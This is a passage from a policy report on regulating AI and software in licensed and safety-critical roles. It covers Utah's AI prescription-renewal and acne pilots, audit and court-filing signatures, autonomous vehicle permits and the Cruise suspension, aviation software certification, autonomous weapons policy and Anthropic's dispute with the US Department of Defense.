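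FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published a week later, addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as the firms the financial regulator already supervises. A technology company could need to comply with financial regulation once its agent can arrange borrowing, facilitate payments or make investment decisions for consumers, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026). Whether regulation applies therefore depends on what the agent can do, much as PSD2 treats reading account data differently from making payments. An agent that compares loans for a customer may need no licence, but its developer should take legal advice before adding a feature that applies for a loan.

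Bank supervisors have concentrated on the banks. In October, Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *Banks Are Embracing AI* that US and European regulators were examining banks' AI agents, cyber security safeguards and ability to recover from serious disruptions. Recovery also matters when customers use agents, because a bank that has to refund unauthorised payments by the next business day needs to know which of thousands of transfers a faulty agent made. It can find out quickly only if agents identify themselves.

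Public services have no comparable position yet. Loosemore, who helped set up the UK's Government Digital Service, says that regulators are concerned with consumers and that no senior figure in government has said how public services will treat agents acting for citizens. A mistaken benefit claim is harder to correct than a mistaken purchase, and the citizen cannot switch to another provider. He wants ministers to set the terms before technology companies set them by default.

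## May an AI system prescribe a drug or sign a document that needs a licence?

Only a licensed person may legally prescribe a drug, sign off a company's accounts or file a lawsuit for a client. An AI system can draft a faultless prescription, but a US pharmacist may not dispense the drug until a licensed prescriber has issued the prescription. The pharmacist has to check who issued it as well as whether the dose makes sense.

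Only the state can issue a medical licence, and it issues them to people. A hospital can therefore let an AI agent write in its patient records but can't let it prescribe, however few mistakes the agent makes. A licence resembles the credentials that identify an agent to a bank or an accounting system, except that an operator can issue those whenever it likes. Each US prescriber has a national identification number that pharmacies can look up. For controlled substances, such as opioids and many ADHD drugs, federal rules also require prescribers to sign electronic prescriptions using two-factor credentials that they may not share.

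### The waiver behind Utah's pilots

Utah has relaxed this limit for a few companies. In 2024, its legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily suspend state rules for an individual company through an agreement that the agency regulating the field must also sign. In October 2025, the office and the state's licensing division signed an agreement with Doctronic, a New York startup. Doctronic's AI system began handling prescription renewals in January 2026.

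The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which has been signed, lets Doctronic's AI authorise renewals of Utah residents' existing prescriptions. The licensing division promises not to enforce its rules against unlicensed practice for this one activity, as long as Doctronic keeps to the terms. It makes a similar promise to physicians who act as the named prescriber for these renewals without dealing with the patient, which might otherwise count as unprofessional conduct. Patients can still sue, and the state can end the agreement at any time for any reason.

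The agreement needs a named physician because Utah can waive only its own rules, and federal law lets pharmacists dispense prescription drugs only on the order of a practitioner licensed by law. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, every prescription in the pilots goes out under a human physician's licence. The AI formally has no licence of its own, but once physicians stop checking each renewal in advance, it makes the decisions under theirs. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania, quoted in PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back*, describes this as giving a medical licence to something that is not human.

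It is unclear whether a physician's name is enough to satisfy federal law. In *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026), the law professor Sara Gerke discusses a later pilot and asks whether an AI tool can prescribe at all, and whether the software is a medical device that needs review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The state's response to such questions is that its pilots do not interfere with the FDA's jurisdiction. The FDA therefore remains free to act, but a company can't determine from that response whether it is breaking federal law.

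### What Doctronic's system may renew

The agreement listed 192 medicines, including blood pressure pills, antidepressants, contraceptives, inhalers and vitamins. The state later removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills, leaving the 190 medicines in Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary*. The list excludes controlled substances, ADHD drugs and injectables. The AI can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug or change a dose.

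The list is also supposed to exclude drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). It does so only loosely, since it includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors normally check with regular blood tests. The memorandum itself proposes requiring a blood test for chlorthalidone, a diuretic, and regular physician visits for patients on certain blood thinners.

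A renewal costs the patient $4 and works as follows:

1. The patient proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacies' dispensing records.
3. The AI asks what the drug is for, whether it works, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health.
4. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the AI recommends a renewal or, in the later phases, sends it to the pharmacy itself, labelled as AI-generated.

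The system must pass a case to a physician if the records show a newer prescription with a different dose, the information conflicts, or the patient's condition seems too complex. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can refer any renewal back to one. Patients may have only a limited number of renewals before they must see a clinician in person or by video.

### How the reviews become lighter

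Utah grants AI systems access in stages. Physicians check every prescription at first and only a sample later. Under the agreement as signed, the first stage covered the first 250 patients. Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026) gives the same figure, but the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* gives the first 250 renewals in each drug class. The state later changed the rule, so each group of medicines now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and only with the state's approval.

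The change matters because, under the original rule, the AI could have gained the right to renew blood thinners on its own by handling 250 prescriptions for blood pressure pills. The original list sorts the drugs into nine classes. If the groups match these classes, physicians will have checked 2,250 prescriptions in advance, 250 per group, by the time the last group leaves full review. Less common groups, such as eye drops for glaucoma, could stay under full review much longer than the rest.

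In October 2026, Utah went further and allowed Nolla Health's AI to issue first prescriptions for acne. The AI examines photos of the patient's face and a questionnaire, then chooses from a short list of creams and gels. It can't prescribe pills, and it must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne.

| Stage | Doctronic: renewals | Nolla: first acne prescriptions |
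|---|---|---|
| Check before issue | A physician reviews every renewal, now for the first 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines | Two physicians must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients |
| Check of every case afterwards | The next 1,000 patients | Up to 500 patients, at least weekly |
| Check of a sample | 5–10% of renewals each month | At least 10% of prescriptions each month, plus all cases with side effects or referrals |

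Nolla's last stage is a monthly sample, according to the state's FAQ and the company's own account in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), though some reports describe it as weekly. In Doctronic's second stage, the agreement requires physicians to review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients, but one of the company's founders describes this stage as a 10% sample.

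Nolla has to agree with physicians 95% of the time and have no serious adverse events before it can advance. Doctronic's earlier agreement lists what to measure, including how often the system agrees with physicians, but sets no pass mark. That was a weakness, because a company and a regulator that both want a pilot to succeed can easily decide afterwards that the results were good enough.

Even with a clear pass mark, such small groups can't reveal rare harm reliably. By the 3/*n* rule, 250 prescriptions without a serious error rule out only error rates above 1.2%, and 100 acne patients without a serious reaction rule out only rates above 3%. That uncertainty is tolerable for acne creams, whose side effects are mostly skin irritation that clears up when the patient stops using them, but much less so for blood thinners, where a mistake can cause a stroke or a fatal bleed.

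The state approved a second, narrower renewal pilot in April 2026. It lets Legion Health's AI renew only psychiatric medicines, and only for stable patients already in treatment.

### What the results show

In May 2026, Utah published results from Doctronic's first five months, when physicians were still checking every renewal. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* report the same figures. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. The first reviewer agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest. After a second physician reviewed the disputed cases, at least one of the two had approved 97% of the recommended renewals.

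At these rates, the AI would recommend renewal for 720 of 1,000 requests and refer the other 280. The first physician would approve about 655 of the 720 renewals, and about 22 would still lack a physician's approval after the second review. Physicians would consider about 87 of the 280 referrals overcautious.

The 91% is the fairer measure because a second physician reviewed only the cases where the first had disagreed with the AI, which could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has started an independent review.

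A more basic problem is that physicians judged each case on the information the AI had collected. If a patient forgets to mention failing kidneys and the AI doesn't detect the problem, the physician is likely to approve the same unsafe renewal, and the case counts as agreement. In its memorandum, the state acknowledges that Surescripts shows which drugs pharmacies have dispensed but lacks blood test results and hospital notes. It recommends that Doctronic encourage patients to share their full records or have a free video visit, and ask those who decline both for a reason. The office did not bar renewals for patients who refuse both because it worried about people with no regular doctor.

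About three months into the pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the state judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

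Doctronic's best-known figure is that its AI's treatment plans matched physicians' in 99.2% of cases. The figure comes from a study of 500 urgent-care video visits. Doctronic's two founders co-wrote the study, and the company cited it in its proposal to the state. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of the visits, so the treatments must often have matched even when the diagnoses differed. This can easily happen in urgent care, where rest and a painkiller suit many complaints.

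The study offers little evidence on renewals, which raise different questions, such as whether a drug that was right two years ago is still right at the same dose. It also measured agreement rather than health. A better test would be to follow the patients for some months and count their hospital visits, especially if they were compared with similar patients who renewed through a clinic.

### The medical board's objection

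The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had started, and on 20 April 2026 called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The board argued that every renewal requires a clinical reassessment, because a patient may have developed side effects, started another drug or stopped benefiting. Without a reassessment, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

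The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) points out that a physician was reviewing every renewal, that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the board's role is advisory. The physician review is a good reason not to stop the pilot in April, but it doesn't address the later phases, in which nobody reviews a renewal before the patient takes the pills. The American College of Physicians focused on those phases in a June letter, arguing that agreement rates alone do not establish that the tool is safe for independent use.

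The state makes its stronger argument in the May memorandum, where it compares the AI with how renewals work in practice. In many clinics, a covering physician works through a queue of requests, looking only briefly at each. Utah pharmacists may already dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. On this view, the board compared the AI with a thorough reassessment that many patients never get.

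The comparison has limits, some of which the memorandum concedes. A pharmacist often knows the patient and can see them. An emergency refill is meant to cover a short gap, whereas the AI can renew a drug for 90 days, and more than once. A patient's past test results also matter most in long-term illness.

The dispute led to closer oversight. The board now has a working group that meets regularly with the AI office and comments on new proposals, and outside evaluators will vet future ones. The state could easily have arranged this before launch. The board was right to object to being left out, whatever one thinks of the AI.

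### Insulin pumps that set their own doses

Under medical device rules, software already doses patients without a physician approving each dose. An automated insulin delivery system combines a glucose sensor, a pump and a control program. The sensor takes a reading about every five minutes, and the program predicts the patient's glucose level and raises, lowers or stops insulin delivery. The FDA approved the first such system in 2016. Most systems still require the patient to enter meals, and most use conventional control algorithms rather than large learned models.

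Insulin is more dangerous than most of the drugs on Doctronic's list, since an overdose can kill within hours. The FDA still allows software to dose it because the manufacturer must first provide evidence about the whole system. A six-month trial of one system, Control-IQ, measured the patients' condition rather than the software's agreement with physicians. In the trial, 168 people with type 1 diabetes used either the automated system or a pump they controlled themselves. The share of time that glucose stayed in the target range rose from 61% to 71% with the automated system and remained at 59% in the other group.

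The pump also detects a wrong dose quickly. If glucose falls too far, the program can stop the insulin within minutes, and if the sensor fails, the pump can return to a preset rate. Doctronic's AI may receive no report of a side effect until the patient asks for the next renewal.

A physician still prescribes the pump and its initial settings. This licensed act happens once, and the device then makes hundreds of small decisions a day under that prescription. Doctronic's renewals are somewhat similar, because they continue a treatment that a clinician chose. Nolla's prescriptions differ more, because no clinician has seen the patient before the AI chooses the treatment.

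FDA review would produce better evidence about prescribing software, but it wouldn't make the software a licensed practitioner. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in the US House in January 2025, would let an AI system qualify as a prescriber if the FDA had authorised it and the state allowed it to prescribe. As a permanent system, this seems better than Utah's waiver, because it would require evidence about the product and wouldn't rely on a physician's name on prescriptions the physician hasn't read.

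It would also help with what Stanford professor Michelle Mello calls scope creep, in which a vendor substantially changes a tool after a regulator has accepted it. A device manufacturer must seek fresh review for significant changes or get a plan for them approved in advance. Utah's agreement limits which tasks the AI may do, but an update to the underlying model could change how well the AI does them.

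### Signatures on audits and lawsuits

Auditors and lawyers can use AI for most of the work that leads up to their signature. For example, software can compare every invoice with every payment, where human auditors would check a sample. But in the United States, a listed company's annual report must include an audit opinion from an independent accounting firm registered with the audit regulator, and an opinion generated by software alone would not meet this requirement. In the UK, the individual accountant who leads the audit must sign in their own name.

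An auditor's signature protects investors, who can't inspect the company's books themselves. The auditor comes from outside the company and could lose their licence for careless work. An AI system that the company runs and configures would offer neither protection, even if it made fewer arithmetic errors than the auditor.

A signature doesn't guarantee that the signer has checked the software's work. In 2025, the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, found that the six largest firms did not formally monitor how automated tools affected the quality of their audits.

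In US federal courts, a lawyer must sign every filing made for a client. By signing, the lawyer certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and found that the legal arguments have a proper basis. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two lawyers submitted a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented, and the judge fined them and their firm $5,000. Courts have since found invented citations in hundreds of other filings. The signing requirement did not prevent these errors, but it allowed judges to penalize lawyers for them.

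The barrier is mostly legal rather than technical. Lawyers file electronically through their own accounts, and an agent with a lawyer's login could submit a document that looked properly signed. A prescription, by contrast, must go through a pharmacist, who may question it.

Federal courts also let people represent themselves. Someone can ask an AI system to draft a complaint, then sign and file it themselves without a lawyer. A patient has no comparable right to write their own prescription. Risk alone doesn't easily explain the difference, because someone who files a bad lawsuit can lose their home. The usual justification is that people have a right of access to the courts, and a state shouldn't make them pay a professional to exercise it.

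### Patient protection, shortages and self-interest

A licence requirement protects patients only if they can find a licensed person. Medical Economics (2026) cites a projection that the United States could be short of up to 86,000 physicians by 2036. In Utah, about 22% of adults have no regular primary care provider, and Doctronic's proposal notes that all but five counties have a shortage of primary care physicians. For a patient running out of blood pressure pills, the alternative to an AI renewal may be no treatment.

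However, the benefits are easy to overstate. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle blames missed medication for 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States and attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription. Even if both figures are right, that is at most 37,500 deaths a year, and some of those patients couldn't afford the drug even if an AI renewed their prescription. AI renewal also doesn't help people who have never seen a doctor about their condition, because they have no prescription to renew.

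Easier renewals can also mean fewer checkups. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, points out that physicians use the end of a prescription as an occasion to call patients in and check for other problems. The original physician may not know that the AI has renewed the drug, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). Utah's cap on consecutive renewals preserves some of these visits, and automatic notices to the original physician would be easy to add.

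Professions also have a financial interest in keeping others out. The economist Morris Kleiner and colleagues found in 2016 that a routine check-up for a child cost 3–16% more in US states that restricted nurse practitioners more tightly, with no detectable gain in quality. North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists, ordered non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. The Supreme Court ruled against the board in 2015, holding that a board controlled by the profession it regulates is exempt from competition law only if the state actively supervises it.

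The members of Utah's medical board who signed the April letter were physicians and physician assistants, who may lose income if AI takes over renewals. Doctronic just as obviously stands to gain, and neither interest shows who is right about the risk. The state can use the pilot to test the board's concern about missed side effects by tracking what happens to patients after a renewal. If those patients do no worse than patients who renew through a clinic, it will be hard to justify requiring a physician to approve each renewal of a low-risk drug in a county with hardly any physicians.

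## When may software drive a car, fly an aircraft or launch a weapon?

Software that steers a car, flies an aircraft or fires a missile sends commands to actuators, and one bad command can kill people within seconds. The law treats the three differently. California allows driverless cars onto public roads in stages, as their makers gather evidence. Aviation authorities approve a design before it carries passengers, and they want engineers to be able to predict how the software will behave. For weapons, governments have mostly issued policies and promises about which decisions humans will continue to make.

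### Levels of driving automation

SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines six levels of driving automation in its standard J3016. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) uses the standard's terms.

| Level | What the software does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns or brakes briefly in an emergency | Drives |
| 1 | Controls steering or speed | Drives and supervises |
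| 2 | Controls steering and speed | Watches the road at all times |
| 3 | Drives in certain conditions | Takes over when the car asks |
| 4 | Drives in certain conditions and stops safely if it can't go on | Nothing, while those conditions last |
| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | Nothing |

At level 2, the person is still the driver, however little they do. In March 2026, US accident investigators blamed two fatal crashes on drivers who had relied too heavily on level 2 systems, according to the law firm Covington's review, *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026). California's permits for autonomous vehicles start at level 3.

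A driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is designed to drive. In 2022, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) gave the robotaxi company Cruise the state's first permit for driverless passenger service, with a narrow domain. Cruise could run 30 cars on select streets in San Francisco, at up to 30 mph, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., but not in heavy rain, fog or smoke.

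Some of these limits are easier to enforce than others. Conventional software can keep a car inside a map boundary or below a set speed. But a car has to recognise heavy smoke to stay out of it, so that limit partly depends on the system it is meant to restrain. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recently recalled its software over how its cars handled heavy smoke, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon's Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*.

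### California's permits

A robotaxi company in California needs permission from two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars may use public roads, and the CPUC decides whether they may carry passengers and charge them. CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs* sets out how its permits build on the DMV's:

| DMV permit | What the CPUC can then allow |
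|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | Free rides with a safety driver |
| Driverless testing | Free rides without a driver, with a constant link to remote staff |
| Deployment | Paid rides, with or without a safety driver |

A company can hold a more advanced permit from one agency than from the other. In spring 2026, Nuro could test its cars without a driver, but it needed a safety driver whenever it carried passengers and couldn't charge fares. Awan (2026) reported both permits.

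The California DMV tightened its rules for autonomous vehicles in April 2026. A car maker must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply for deployment (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). For heavy trucks, which the state had previously excluded, each figure is 500,000.

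The mileage alone is weak evidence of safety. By the 3/*n* rule, 100,000 miles without a crash rule out only crash rates above about one per 33,000 miles, while American drivers have a police-reported crash roughly once every 500,000 miles. Approval therefore depends mostly on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. The DMV must be satisfied that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk", but Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) points out that the rules don't define the term. This gives the department a lot of discretion, and companies can't know in advance what evidence will be enough.

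Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has gone furthest through this process. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) traces the growth of its service area. In August 2023, Waymo could offer paid driverless rides in San Francisco and parts of San Mateo County. The CPUC added parts of Los Angeles in March 2024, San José in May 2025, and further parts of Northern and Southern California in August 2026. The earlier expansions each took the CPUC about two months or less after the DMV agreed. The latest took almost nine months, partly because CPUC staff wanted to know how Waymo would keep unaccompanied children out of its cars and protect riders during major disruptions.

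San Diego's public transport agency objected to the last expansion because it feared that stalled cars would block its trolley tracks. It cited a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025, and also wanted local governments to have a say. The CPUC ruled these objections out of order, because road safety is the DMV's job and the commission had already decided against a local veto. Under the DMV's new rules, however, local officials can now declare an area off limits in an emergency, and a company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes.

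### How Cruise lost its access

On 2 October 2023, a vehicle hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw the person into the path of a driverless Cruise car. According to the California DMV's suspension order (2023), the Cruise car braked hard and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath, and moved about 20 feet at up to 7 mph before stopping again.

A car has no fallback that is safe in every situation, whereas a market can reject a suspicious order and a gas plant can shut down. Pulling over is usually sensible after a collision, but to respond safely here, the car had to detect that somebody was underneath it.

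Cruise met officials the next day. According to the DMV's order, the video Cruise showed them ended at the first stop, and the company did not mention the second movement. The department heard about that movement from another agency and received the full footage on 13 October. On 24 October, it suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing with immediate effect. The main reasons given in California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) were that the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information.

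The DMV let Cruise keep its permit to test with a safety driver. To regain its driverless permits, Cruise had to show that it had corrected the deficiencies, but neither Cruise nor the DMV faced a deadline. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The suspension took effect quickly once the DMV had the facts, but the DMV relied on the company for them, and driverless cars kept carrying passengers for three weeks after the crash. Misleading the regulator is therefore itself a safety problem, because staged access depends on regulators having accurate evidence when they decide whether to widen it. The new rules require companies to report more, including system failures, immobilised cars and hard braking.

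### What the safety data cover

In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published the most detailed comparison with human drivers, in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. They took human crash rates per mile from police records in the cities where Waymo operates, adjusted them for unreported injuries, and weighted them towards the streets Waymo's cars use most. Over 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025, Waymo's cars were in 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than expected from these human rates. Such crashes are rare, so the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 39% to 99%. There were 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo later reported a 91% reduction in serious-injury crashes over 127 million miles up to September 2025.

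This is strong evidence, even though it comes from the company. Waymo has to report crashes to NHTSA, so outsiders can check much of it, and the gap is too wide for modest errors in the benchmark to explain. It is weaker evidence about deaths. Americans drive about 80 million miles for each traffic death, so by the 3/*n* rule a fleet would need to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse than human drivers. The benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars, so a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat.

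Crash rates also don't capture everything driverless cars do badly. A car that delays an ambulance, for example, may harm the patient without appearing in any crash record. In July 2026, the federal government told developers to stop their cars from getting in the way of police, fire engines and ambulances, according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway trips after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. The cars had also repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses.

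### Federal, UN, British and Indian rules

US car makers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal standards, which cover things like brakes, lights and mirrors. Waymo's current fleet has ordinary controls, so it fits these standards. Zoox's robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals, so it needed an exemption. NHTSA (2026) exempted it from parts of eight standards for two years, starting on 31 July 2026. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* gives the limit as 2,500 vehicles a year.

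NHTSA did not base the exemption on how well the software drives. It wrote that "there are no performance requirements" for a system that replaces a human driver, and that it can't demand better driving when it decides on an exemption, as quoted in Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026). The brake standard sets how quickly the car must stop once the brakes are on, but no federal standard covers whether the software brakes when a child runs into the road. NHTSA did add a form of staged access by issuing operational authorisations that may expand as Zoox's technology matures.

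NHTSA can still investigate crashes and order recalls, and it wants to add driving tests. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told Bloomberg he aims to finalise requirements before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. A consortium that will gather data for the standards has three years of funding from summer 2026, so NHTSA may have to finalise the rules before the research is complete. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*, published in September, also includes the first competency standards in the national strategy.

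Congress may act sooner. The SELF DRIVE Act would set federal safety standards and override state laws on autonomous vehicles (Bloomberg Government, *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads*, 2026). A House subcommittee advanced it by 12 votes to 11 in February (The Lobby News, *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, 2026). If federal law displaced California's permits before NHTSA had finished its tests, no US regulator would check how well a car drives before it carried passengers.

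In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) explains that a manufacturer must have an audited safety management system, monitor its vehicles after launch, and show that they drive at least as well as a competent human. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the rules rely on a safety case rather than a single pass mark. The United States supported the rules, but they won't bind anyone there unless NHTSA adopts them. Adopting them would be awkward because US law requires objective standards, and Morrison wants manufacturers to "know with certainty" whether a vehicle passes. A fixed test is easier to enforce than a safety case, which assessors may disagree about. But developers can train for a fixed test, and a safety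 case can cover situations that no test includes.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also holds software to the standard of a "careful and competent" human driver. A company that wants to sell a self-driving car must take legal responsibility for how it drives. The government planned to have the whole system running in the second half of 2027 and brought small passenger pilots forward to 2026.

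India has no comparable route. The Motor Vehicles Act of 1988 requires a driver to keep the vehicle under "effective control" at all times. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues, 2026) cites legal commentators who conclude that this in effect rules out levels 4 and 5. Lawmakers in 1988 were probably not thinking of driverless cars, but because the Act requires a driver, even an excellent safety record would not make such cars legal.

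### Why aircraft need predictable software

Regulators approve the design of an airliner before it enters service. A failure that could destroy the aircraft must be extremely unlikely, which engineers take to mean less than one in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause it. To show this rate by testing alone, the 3/*n* rule would require three billion flight hours without such a failure. The world's airlines together would need decades to fly three billion hours.

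Certification therefore covers how engineers wrote the software as well as how it performs. Under DO-178C, the standard that US and European regulators accept, the strictest rules apply to software whose failure could bring down the aircraft. Developers must trace every requirement to the code that fulfils it and every piece of code back to a requirement. They must also show that each condition in each decision affects the outcome as intended. A neural network is hard to trace this way because its millions of learned numbers don't correspond to individual requirements. Assessors of industrial safety equipment face the same difficulty.

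The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has tried to open a route. Its 2024 guidance on machine learning divides applications into three levels:

- **Level 1** assists people, for instance by spotting a runway in a camera image and showing it to the pilot.
- **Level 2** works in a team with people. It can take decisions and act, but a person supervises and can step in.
- **Level 3** acts with much more independence, and the guidance does not yet cover it.

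EASA's guidance covers only models that finish learning before approval and stay frozen in service. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap similarly distinguishes AI that has learned from AI that is still learning. In November 2025, EASA proposed more formal specifications for the same first two levels as its guidance. Because both documents stop at those levels, a developer can discuss an AI co-pilot with EASA but not an AI captain.

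Conventional automation already has far more authority than these levels suggest. Since 1988, the software on Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners has normally prevented pilots from banking or climbing more steeply than its limits allow. On F-16 fighters, a system takes over if the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot doesn't react. The US Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots, some of whom had lost consciousness.

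Garmin's Autoland, certified in 2020 for certain small aircraft, can replace the pilot altogether. It chooses an airport, talks to air traffic control in a synthetic voice, lands and stops the engine. It was first used in a real emergency in December 2025, in Colorado. Regulators could accept it because it takes over when no pilot is able to land, so even a moderately reliable system would save lives.

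Software can also have authority without being able to move the controls. On most airliners, the collision avoidance system only issues instructions to the pilots to climb or descend. In 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction instead of the system's and collided with an aircraft whose crew had followed the system. All 71 people on the two aircraft died. International rules now make clear that pilots must follow the system even if a controller tells them the opposite.

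Predictable software can still be dangerous. On Boeing's 737 MAX, a program called MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. It relied on one sensor at a time. When that sensor failed, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, as its designers had specified, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019. Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft, for 20 months in the United States. Tracing code to requirements doesn't help if the requirements are wrong, so a learned model that has to pass this process would still need a second sensor and a limit on how far it could move the controls, both of which MCAS lacked.

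### What US policy requires of autonomous weapons

US policy doesn't require a person to approve each shot an autonomous weapon fires. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander may meet this requirement by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to activate the weapon.

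Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces use them. Developers must test each weapon in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt, and again after substantial changes. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews if there is an urgent military need.

Some weapons don't need this review, including supervised systems that defend ships and bases against attacks too fast for people to counter, as long as they don't select humans as targets. The US Navy's Phalanx gun has been able to track and shoot down incoming missiles by itself since 1980. In 2003, another such defence, a US Patriot battery, shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members after its software misclassified the aircraft as a missile.

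The directive is department policy, so a later secretary can change it. The laws of war apply to every weapon, and commanders remain responsible for attacks. But at the start of 2026, after more than a decade of UN talks, no treaty dealt specifically with autonomous weapons.

### Promises about nuclear launch

Some nuclear states have declared stricter limits for nuclear weapons. In 2022, the United States committed to keeping a person involved in all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, and Britain and France made similar commitments. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia did not join either statement.

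None of this is a treaty. The Biden–Xi agreement has no inspections or penalties. Inspectors can count missile silos, but they couldn't easily find out what software a command centre runs. In December 2024, Congress passed a law saying that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. The provision is a statement of policy, which is weaker than a prohibition.

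A promise that covers only the decision to launch still allows AI in early warning, where a system with read-only access could lead a president to believe that missiles were on their way. In 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it to be a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved many more. The 2022 US commitment is better because it also covers the information used to make the decision.

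### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

An AI supplier can also restrict the use of its models in weapons. In July 2025, Anthropic signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the Department of Defense. Early in 2026, the department demanded that its AI suppliers permit any lawful use. Anthropic refused to drop its exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, though he accepted that such weapons might one day be needed for national defence.

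On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for firms linked to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a separate law.

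The department's best argument is that elected officials and the law should decide how the armed forces fight, and that a commander can't have a weapon whose maker may object to a mission. Anthropic's exception based on reliability withstands this argument better than its exception for surveillance. Any engine maker would warn a customer that its product wasn't reliable enough for a certain use. The limit on surveillance is a policy judgement on which the company has no special expertise, although surveillance law may well have gaps.

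A supplier's limit binds only its own customers. OpenAI reached an agreement with the department within hours. It said its contract also ruled out directing autonomous weapons, and that its models would run only in the cloud. The cloud condition is more reliable, because a drone that loses its radio link can't call a model in a data centre, however the contract is interpreted.

### Why a good record counts for more on the road

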